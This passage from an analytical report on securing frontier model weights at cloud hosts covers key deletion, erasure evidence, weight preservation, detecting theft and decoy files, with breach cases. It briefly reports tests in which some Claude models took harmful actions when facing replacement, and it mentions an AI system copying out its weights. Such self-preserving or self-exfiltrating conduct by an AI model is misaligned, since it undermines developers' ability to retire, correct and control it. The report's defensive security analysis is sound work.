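Snapshot schedules usually delete old snapshots as they create new ones. If someone deletes the schedule or the disk, the software may stop managing the existing snapshots or keep the last one as a precaution. These orphaned snapshots can last indefinitely. A monthly check for snapshots whose original disk or schedule no longer exists should find most of them.

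Access granted for a test or migration should expire on the same date as the copy. If permission to use an encryption key outlasts its purpose, it may let someone open a different copy later.

Even after a rule deletes something, the provider may keep it for a while so that customers can undo mistakes.

| Deleted item | Period in which the customer may be able to restore it | How long it can remain with the provider |
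|---|---|---|
| AWS customer-managed key | 7 to 30 days (30 by default), sometimes a day longer | The same, apart from hardware cluster backups |
| Google key | 30 days by default | Up to 45 days more |
| Google customer data | Up to 30 days, depending on the service | Up to about 180 days in total, including backups |

Google Cloud says that removing customer data from its active systems generally takes about two months, and that backups account for the rest of the deletion period. If a host deletes a file on 1 January 2027, the last trace could remain until 30 June. If the host schedules the file's encryption key for destruction on the same day, with the default settings, the key should be gone from Google's systems by 17 March. In the meantime, nobody can use the key unless an administrator restores it.

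The first column of periods matters more for theft, because an intruder with an administrator's login can cancel a deletion and restore a key but cannot use that login to reach Google's internal backups. Hosts should therefore restrict permission to restore keys as tightly as permission to use them. Shortening the recovery period would also reduce this risk, but it would give staff less time to cancel a malicious deletion. For a key that staff have already disabled and monitored for a month, AWS's minimum of seven days is probably enough.

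### What evidence a host can give

A host that has deleted a model's weights can usually give the developer several kinds of evidence:

- **Key records.** AWS logs both the request to delete a key and the deletion itself. On Google Cloud, a destroyed key version stays in the customer's list of keys, according to Google Cloud's *Delete Cloud KMS resources*, unless someone separately removes the listing.
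- **A failed restore.** Before destroying the key, staff put a harmless file on a disk under the same key, take a snapshot and show that they can restore it. Afterwards, the same attempt should fail.
- **Lists of copies.** The host shows that its disks, snapshots, caches and registries no longer contain the copies in the inventory. An auditor can produce the lists independently.
- **A certificate.** BitRaser's account of the NIST guidance says that each erased storage device needs one, with its model and serial number, the method and tool, the type of verification, and the people responsible. A cloud snapshot has no serial number of its own, so the host should give the inventory and key numbers instead.

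Inspecting the storage proves little about cryptographic erasure, because the encrypted data looks the same before and after. The evidence has to come from how the key was handled. A developer that held the only wrapping key and destroyed it needs much less evidence from the host.

Encrypting, expiring and deleting copies cannot prove that no other copy exists. A host can show that it destroyed a particular key, but it cannot show that nobody saved a data key, wrote decrypted weights to another disk or copied the model before it was retired. A failed restore tests only one snapshot, so a copy encrypted under a different key may still be recoverable. A deletion certificate should therefore list what the host erased and which accounts it searched, rather than promise that all copies are gone, which no host can verify.

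In January 2026, a standard for erasing data in cloud and virtual storage was still in development, and what counts as "proof" of sanitisation was still an open question, according to slides for the webinar *The Storage Security Shake-Up* (Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues, 2026). Until the standard is finished, the developer and host should agree in their contract on what evidence of erasure the host will supply.

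### The case for keeping retired models

Some developers have reasons never to delete a model completely. In Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025), the company promised to keep the weights of all its publicly released models for at least as long as it exists. The promise also covers future models that see significant internal use. Anthropic gives four reasons:

- Some users value a particular model even when newer ones are more capable.
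- Researchers can learn from comparing past models with current ones.
- In tests, some Claude models took harmful actions when they faced replacement and had no other recourse, so preservation might make such behaviour less likely.
- Models might have morally relevant preferences or experiences, which Anthropic calls the most speculative reason.

In *Anthropic Commits To Model Weight Preservation*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz welcomed Anthropic's promise and said it went further than anything he had seen from other AI companies.

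In *On model weight preservation*, the mathematician Haggstrom accepts that these reasons make a considerable case for keeping weights, but he objects to an unconditional promise to do so. He imagines a developer discovering, months after release, that a model is extremely good at designing biological weapons. Keeping the weights could then be reckless, since an outsider might steal them or an AI system might copy them out. He also rejects the argument about models that resist replacement, because he thinks a developer should never have deployed a model that it has to placate.

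Haggstrom's main objection is strongest for a model far more dangerous than anything else a thief could obtain. For most retired models, the danger from theft falls as freely available models catch up. A dangerous model may also be worth studying, and a reader of Haggstrom's essay suggested keeping one offline in a maximum-security facility until a fixed deletion date. Anthropic's announcement includes no exception for such a model. Adding one would have little downside and would not weaken the promise for ordinary models.

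The developer can keep its preservation promise with one or two copies of its own, so every host can delete its copies. But a model may stay in use after it is retired. Anthropic retired Claude Opus 3 on 5 January 2026 and still offers it to paying users, according to Anthropic's *An update on our model deprecation commitments for Claude Opus 3*. It has not promised to do this for other models, though *Model deprecations* says the company hopes to make past models publicly available again. A host should therefore ask for a written end date for the model's use before destroying any keys.

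At the 2 cents per gigabyte per month assumed earlier, storing two copies of a 1 TB model for 20 years costs only $9,600, but the risk of theft adds up. If each copy has a 1 per cent chance of being stolen each year, the chance that at least one will be stolen over 20 years is 33 per cent. Reducing the annual chance to 0.1 per cent lowers that to about 4 per cent. An archive therefore needs much stronger protection than an ordinary backup, and this is feasible because nobody needs the files quickly.

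An archive that has to last for decades has several other requirements:

- **A key that outlives its holders.** The developer can split the key so that, for example, any three of five people can rebuild it. Neither one thief nor one resignation is then enough to compromise or lose it.
- **Renewed encryption.** The procedure in Google Cloud's *Re-encrypting data* is to decrypt the data with the old key, encrypt it with a new one, then disable or destroy the old key. For weights, this should happen on an isolated machine. If only the wrapping key needs replacing, staff can re-encrypt the small data key without exposing the weights.
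- **Limits on each drive key.** Chandramouli, Suhler and colleagues report that the 2025 standard for the encryption in most self-encrypting drives recommends using one key for at most 1 TiB (about 1.1 TB). A 1 TB model fits within that limit, but a 2 TB model would need at least two keys.
- **New hardware.** Staff have to move the files to new drives every few years, check the hashes and erase the old drives. Otherwise each move leaves another secondary copy.
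- **Working software.** The archive should include the model's configuration and serving software, and staff should occasionally test that the model still runs.

The developer should also decide in advance whether, if it closes, a neutral custodian will take over the archive or the key holders will destroy their key shares. Anthropic's promise covers only the company's lifetime, and after that a buyer or liquidator could end up with drives full of old models and no security team.

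## Whether a theft from a secondary copy would be noticed

Encryption and expiry dates reduce the number of copies a thief can use, but some readable copies will exist as long as a host serves the model. If someone takes one, the host can find out only from its records, its network traffic or something the thief does later.

### Four steps from theft to discovery

For a host's records to reveal a theft, four things have to happen:

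1. **Someone knows about the copy.** An alert about an unlisted disk may still go off, but the person who reads it will not know that the disk holds a frontier model.
2. **The platform records the access.**
3. **The record reaches someone who knows what the copy is worth.** At LastPass, this took 18 days.
4. **That person recognises the theft in time.** Here, "in time" means while the records still exist and the host can still investigate.

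Suppose, for illustration, that the four steps have a 60, 80, 70 and 50 per cent chance of success, each assuming that the earlier steps succeeded. The chance of noticing the theft is then 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.7 × 0.5 = 0.168, or about 17 per cent. The table shows how this result changes if the host improves only one step.

| Step | Assumed chance | Overall chance if this step improves by 10 points | Overall chance if this step never fails |
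|---|---|---|---|
| Someone knows about the copy | 60% | 19.6% | 28% |
| The platform records the access | 80% | 18.9% | 21% |
| The record reaches the right person | 70% | 19.2% | 24% |
| That person recognises the theft in time | 50% | 20.2% | 34% |

Improving the weakest step would raise the overall chance of noticing a theft the most, because that chance is the product of the success rates at all four steps. It may still be better to start with another step, since turning on a data log takes an administrator a few minutes, while teaching analysts to tell a theft from a routine restore could take months. No single improvement would raise the host's overall chance above 34 per cent. To notice four thefts in five, the host would need a success rate of about 95 per cent at every step.

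Multiplying the four figures gives the wrong answer if each is an average over all copies, because the steps tend to succeed or fail together. A team that lists its copies probably also keeps good logs and reads them. In the example below, half the copies are in well-run accounts and half in neglected ones, and the averages are the same as before.

| | Well-run accounts | Neglected accounts | Average |
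|---|---|---|---|
| Someone knows about the copy | 90% | 30% | 60% |
| The platform records the access | 95% | 65% | 80% |
| The record reaches the right person | 90% | 50% | 70% |
| That person recognises the theft in time | 80% | 20% | 50% |
| All four | 62% | 2% | 32% |

If thieves chose copies at random, the host would notice 32 per cent of thefts, almost twice the first estimate. But a thief who can choose will take one from a neglected account, where the chance of being noticed is only 2 per cent. An average over all copies can therefore make a host look much safer than it is.

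A host can replace these assumptions with results from its own drills, using planted files like those used to test a search. Someone reads the files as a thief would and counts how many of the reads pass each step. Suppose that in 20 drills the team knew about 12 of the copies, had records of the reads for 10 of those, passed 7 of the records to the right person and recognised 3 as thefts. It would have noticed 15 per cent of the simulated thefts. With only 20 drills, the true rate could be from about 3 to 38 per cent, but the host would still learn that it lost the most cases at the first step.

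### What the default logs record

The second step depends on the type of copy and on settings that many administrators never change. The table assumes that nobody has turned on extra logging.

| Copy | What the platform records | Who holds the record | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files in an AWS bucket, including recovery copies | Changes to the bucket, but not downloads | Host | 90 days |
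| AWS disk snapshot | Creation, copying and sharing, but not direct reads | Host | 90 days |
| Files behind an Azure storage link | Total usage, but not who downloaded what | Owner of the storage account | Up to 93 days |
| Node-local cache | Usually logins to the machine, but not reads of the files | Whoever runs the cluster | Often a few weeks, or until someone removes the machine |
| Container package | Usually downloads from the registry, but not transfers between nodes | Registry's administrators | Depends on the registry |
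| Copy in a customer's data centre | Whatever the customer has set up | Customer | Customer decides |
| Offline drive | Nothing, unless the custodian keeps a sign-out sheet | Custodian | As long as the custodian keeps it |

The row for each type of storage also applies to staging copies kept there, but the people who run test systems are less likely to have added their own logging.

Default logging settings record changes much better than reads, and stealing a copy may require only a read. The key service's log can partly fill this gap, because decrypting a file often leaves an entry there even when the download is not logged. That entry stands out if the key protects only a recovery copy, but it is much harder to spot if hundreds of serving machines use the same key every day.

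The third step is harder for hosted weights than for a company's own data. An analyst at the host may see that an account read a large file but not know which model it contains or how much harm its theft could do. The developer would know immediately, but sees the log only if the host shares it. An inventory label that the host's alert software can read, such as "frontier weights, call the developer", would help the analyst recognize the file and know whom to contact.

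### How much a terabyte gives away

Size is the most common reason for thinking that someone would notice a theft of weights. These are the transfer times for a complete 1 TB model, and for the tenth of it that Nevo and colleagues advise treating as the useful part:

| Speed of the transfer | 1 TB | 100 GB |
|---|---|---|
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours | 13 minutes |
| 100 megabits per second | 22 hours | 2.2 hours |
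| 10 megabits per second | 9.3 days | 22 hours |
| 1 megabit per second | 93 days | 9.3 days |

A thief can choose between a fast transfer that stands out and a slow one that takes days. How slow the transfer must be to avoid notice depends on the other traffic. Suppose a serving cluster produces a million tokens per second at about four bytes each. Its answers amount to 32 megabits per second, plus some overhead, so even a theft at 10 megabits per second would noticeably increase the outgoing traffic. But if a backup account copies 50 TB to another region every night, an extra terabyte adds only 2 per cent.

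The large size of model weights helps reveal a theft most where the weights are in use, and much less where backups and test copies share a network with other bulky data. It also helps only if someone monitors the route the thief takes. IAPS lists three routes out of a data centre: the main network, the separate network that administrators use to manage machines, and covert channels, so a limit on the main network does not affect the other two.

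Some developers limit outbound traffic so that files as large as model weights take longer to steal. Anthropic's *Activating ASL3 Protections* describes "preliminary" limits on data leaving the secure environments that hold its weights. The company's systems can block traffic when they detect unusual bandwidth use that could be a theft. Anthropic expects to tighten the limits over time until it would be very difficult to steal the weights before someone noticed, even for a thief who had broken into much of its network. It also found that setting limits forced it to work out how data leaves its systems, which improved its ability to detect and respond to intrusions.

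Anthropic introduced the limits in May 2025, alongside controls such as requiring two people to authorise access to the weights. Its full report on these measures, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), presents them as protection against non-state attackers and says the first version will almost certainly be imperfect. The report is good evidence that a leading developer considers the method practical, but Anthropic does not publish the limits themselves or any test of how quickly they would detect a theft.

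These limits are unlikely to cover most secondary copies at a host, because the developer can restrict traffic only at the edge of a network it controls, and a backup in a host's account is outside that network. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP) promises strong protection against corporate espionage teams. *Anthropic is (probably) not meeting its RSP security commitments* argues that this has to include teams at Google, Microsoft and Amazon, which host Anthropic's models. Anthropic's limit would not apply if an employee of a host copied the weights from one part of the host's network to another. AWS's ban on staff signing in to Bedrock's serving machines addresses part of this risk, but does not protect copies stored elsewhere.

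Transfers inside a cloud can also avoid a limit the host has set, because sharing a snapshot with an outside account sends nothing across the host's own internet connection. The *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026), based on investigations by Google's subsidiary Mandiant, describes how attackers can copy a virtual machine's disk without touching the machine. They break into the hypervisor, the software that runs the virtual machines, and clone the disk from the storage beneath it. Security software on the virtual machine does not detect the copying, and the hypervisor often cannot run such software.

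A host can set much stricter limits on accounts that only store weights. A recovery account does not need to send anything to the internet, so its limit can be zero, with restores allowed only to named internal accounts. Any attempt to send data elsewhere would then fail and raise an alert. A staging account needs some outgoing traffic, but if it normally sends 1 GB a day and the alert is set at 5 GB, a thief would need at least 200 days to take 1 TB unnoticed, or 20 days to take 100 GB.

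### How victims find out about intrusions

Mandiant's investigations of targeted attacks in 2025 provide the best recent data on how organisations discover intrusions of any kind.

| How the victim first found out | All intrusions | Ransomware |
|---|---|---|
| Its own staff or tools | 52% | 41% |
| An outside organisation | 34% | 15% |
| The attacker | 14% | 44% |

The share of intrusions that victims detected themselves rose from 43 per cent in 2024, which is an improvement if the two years' cases are comparable. Still, almost half of the victims learned of the intrusion from someone else. Ransomware victims often hear from the attacker, who wants to be paid.

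A thief who wants to run a model privately has no reason to send a ransom note. Outsiders are also less likely to notice the theft. Stolen card numbers lead to fraud complaints, and stolen customer records turn up for sale, but a model on a private computer affects nobody who would complain. Police, intelligence agencies and security companies sometimes find a victim's data while watching an attacker's servers. They could find stolen weights this way too, but a developer can't rely on it.

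The 52 per cent figure also covers only intrusions that someone discovered, since Mandiant can't investigate the rest. Nobody knows what share of all intrusions is discovered, but if it were half, victims would have found about 26 per cent of the total.

The time before discovery is a bigger problem for weights. The median intrusion lasted 14 days before anyone found it, up from 11 days in 2024, and the median for espionage was 122 days. A thief could take 1.5 TB in 14 days at 10 megabits per second, or 1 TB in 122 days at less than 0.8 megabits per second, slower than a typical video call. At that lower speed, the theft would probably go unnoticed in the traffic of any busy account without a strict limit.

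Long intrusions also outlast the logs. Cases involving BRICKSTORM, a program that gives attackers hidden access, lasted 393 days on average. A host that kept only 90 days of logs and discovered such an intrusion on its last day would have records for less than a quarter of it. Even in a 122-day intrusion, the first 32 days would be missing, and the thief may have copied the weights then. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) recommends keeping logs well beyond 90 days and sending them to central storage. For weights, two years would be a sensible minimum, since logs of a few accounts cost little to store.

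The host may therefore discover an intrusion without learning whether the intruder took the weights. Mandiant warns that organisations in this position may have to assume the worst case and disclose it. The EU code's five-day deadline for an initial report may pass long before the investigation ends.

### How earlier leaks of weights came to light

The two best-known leaks of weights became public because someone posted the files. In February 2023, Meta announced LLaMA, a family of language models, and gave the weights to researchers who applied for them. About a week later, someone posted a download link on the message board 4chan, and copies spread too widely for Meta to recall them.

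In January 2024, an anonymous user uploaded a model called "miqu" to Hugging Face. People who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of Mistral's commercial models. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked a quantised version of an older model.

Both leaks appear to have started with people who had legitimate access, so there may have been no break-in to detect. Mensch said the leaked miqu file contained a watermark, a hidden identifier in the model. If a developer gives each customer or host a different watermark, it can work out whose copy leaked, but only once it has the stolen file or can test the model. If the people responsible had kept LLaMA and miqu to themselves, Meta and Mistral might still not know.

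A case from October 2026 shows what can happen when thieves don't publish what they take. On 6 October, Fireworks AI, which runs open models for other businesses and has more than 10,000 customers, found that someone was misusing its internal credentials. According to *Fireworks AI Breach* (David, 2026), the company said in its first bulletin that it had no evidence of access to customers' models. In an update on 9 November, it said that the attacker had reached secrets, datasets and incomplete model weights in a limited set of accounts.

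Fireworks discovered the intrusion 34 days before announcing that it had affected weights. Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026) quotes the company's phrase "incomplete models", which could mean models still in training or files with parts missing. The difference matters a great deal to the customers who own them.

A second intrusion began at an outside cloud provider that hosted Fireworks' research machines, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*. On 24 October, the attackers used their access to the provider to reach the development machines and run their own program there. Someone familiar with the matter told Bloomberg, whose article Claims Journal carried, that the breach included tens of thousands of files.

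杨 (2026) reports in *Fireworks AI更新安全事件通报* that Fireworks detected the second intrusion on the day it happened. Its customers found out later. The software company Notion heard about an incident on 2 November and learned on 6 November that the attackers might have accessed its customers' data. The owner of the data can therefore still be unaware of an intrusion a week after the host notices it.

Fireworks links the attacks to a criminal group that sells stolen access to language models, so the weights may not have been the main target. Stolen access is also easier to notice than stolen weights, because the criminals run models at the victim's expense. Greig cites cases in which this raised victims' cloud bills by more than $100,000 in a day. A thief who runs stolen weights on other computers adds nothing to the victim's bill.

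In the same month, a thief used a service provider's stolen credentials to read driving licence data about 149,346 people from cloud storage that Uber had set up for the provider. Uber's cloud security team was responsible for monitoring that storage. According to *Uber Breach Exposes 149,346 Driver's Licenses via Vendor* (Delgado, 2026), the team got no alert because the credentials were valid, and Uber learned of the theft only when the provider told it on 9 October. TechCrunch has linked the provider to Fireworks, but Uber has not confirmed this.

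There is no publicly known case of a state secretly stealing a frontier model's weights. This is only weak evidence that it has not happened, because a careful theft would not be visible to the public.

### Decoy model files

A decoy file, often called a canary, is one that no legitimate user has any reason to touch, so any use of it is suspicious. This avoids the main problem with ordinary alerts, which is telling a thief from an engineer who is doing routine work. NVIDIA's *Defending AI Model Files from Unauthorized Access with Canaries* describes a version made for AI models:

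1. A security engineer registers a unique web hostname with an alert service.
2. The engineer adds a short piece of code to a model file in Pickle, a Python format that can run code when a program loads it.
3. The engineer gives the file a tempting name and puts it in a private location that authorised users are unlikely to visit.
4. If someone copies the file and loads it, the hidden code looks up the hostname.
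5. The alert service sees the lookup and notifies the security team.

Unlike a log on the host's side, the alarm can work even after the file has left the host's network. NVIDIA says such files are easy to make, need almost no maintenance and cause few false alarms if placed well. Its account includes a working prototype but no figures on how often the method catches intruders.

A decoy in the safetensors format raises no alarm when someone loads it, because the format does not run code. NVIDIA itself prefers safetensors for security, and an old Pickle file might look suspicious among modern safetensors files. Recent versions of PyTorch also block the code in a Pickle decoy by default. A professional thief would probably load a stolen model on a machine with no internet connection, where the lookup fails. Even if the alarm goes off, the thief may already have real weights too.

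An alarm on the storage works with any file format. The host puts a decoy file of random numbers in a bucket, turns on data access logging there, and sends an urgent alert whenever anyone reads the file. The alert can arrive while the thief is still downloading. The alarm will not go off if the thief takes a snapshot of a whole disk containing a decoy, because a snapshot does not open individual files. The host would need a separate alarm for snapshots of that disk.

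Adding decoys raises the chance that a thief takes one. If an account has three real copies and one decoy, a thief who takes one copy at random has a 25 per cent chance of picking the decoy. With nine decoys, the chance rises to 75 per cent. Nine full-size decoys of a 1 TB model would cost about $180 a month at the storage price assumed earlier. The decoys need realistic headers and sizes, because a thief who can tell them from the real copies will avoid them.

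Decoy passwords and access keys are cheaper and may catch more intruders. NVIDIA's example is a fake credential placed where only an intruder would look. The intruders at Uber in 2016 and at Imperva each found a real access key before they reached any backups. A fake key in a test script could have raised an alarm at that point if they had tried it.

Staff can place decoys only in accounts they know about, so a decoy file does not directly protect a copy in a forgotten account. A decoy key can still help if the thief finds it on the way there. Each decoy should have an entry in the inventory, and routine scanners and backup software should skip it to avoid false alarms.

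### Whether a host can rely on detection

The case for relying on detection is that a thief has to do much more than read one file. An intruder may need to break in, look for credentials, list the storage, gain permission to use a key and move the data. If the host had an independent 20 per cent chance of noticing each of these five actions, it would have a 67 per cent chance of noticing at least one, compared with a 17 per cent chance of noticing the theft from the records of the copy alone.

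Strict alerts that would constantly raise false alarms on customer records are also practical for finished weights. Discovering an intruder late still has some value, because developers release new models every few months. A host that discovers an intruder after 122 days has lost one model but may be able to protect the next.

However, a valid login can make all five actions look normal at once, so the host's chances of noticing each one are not independent. Suppose 60 per cent of thieves have a login that makes everything they do look routine. Even if the host notices 67 per cent of the others, it notices only 27 per cent overall. The thefts from LastPass and from Uber's provider both involved valid credentials.

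A host also has to detect the theft of weights sooner than the theft of most data, because a developer can't withdraw weights once they are stolen. At 1 gigabit per second, the host has about two hours to notice and stop the transfer of a 1 TB model, and less than half an hour for a 200 GB quantised build. The typical intrusion goes undetected for two weeks.

The argument that a theft would go unnoticed is more convincing for untracked copies, because nobody sets up strict alerts for a copy they have forgotten. For a recovery account with its own key, no outgoing internet traffic and an alert for every read, detection may well be good enough, at least against criminals. Detection is much less certain against attackers with a leading state's resources, who may be able to switch off the alerts or delete the logs.

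A developer should ask its host for drill results for each type of copy rather than a general assurance that the host monitors its systems. The most useful figure is how long a person takes to block the transfer after a dummy file is first read. If that takes four hours and the account used can send data at 1 gigabit per second, a thief could take 1.8 TB before being blocked.
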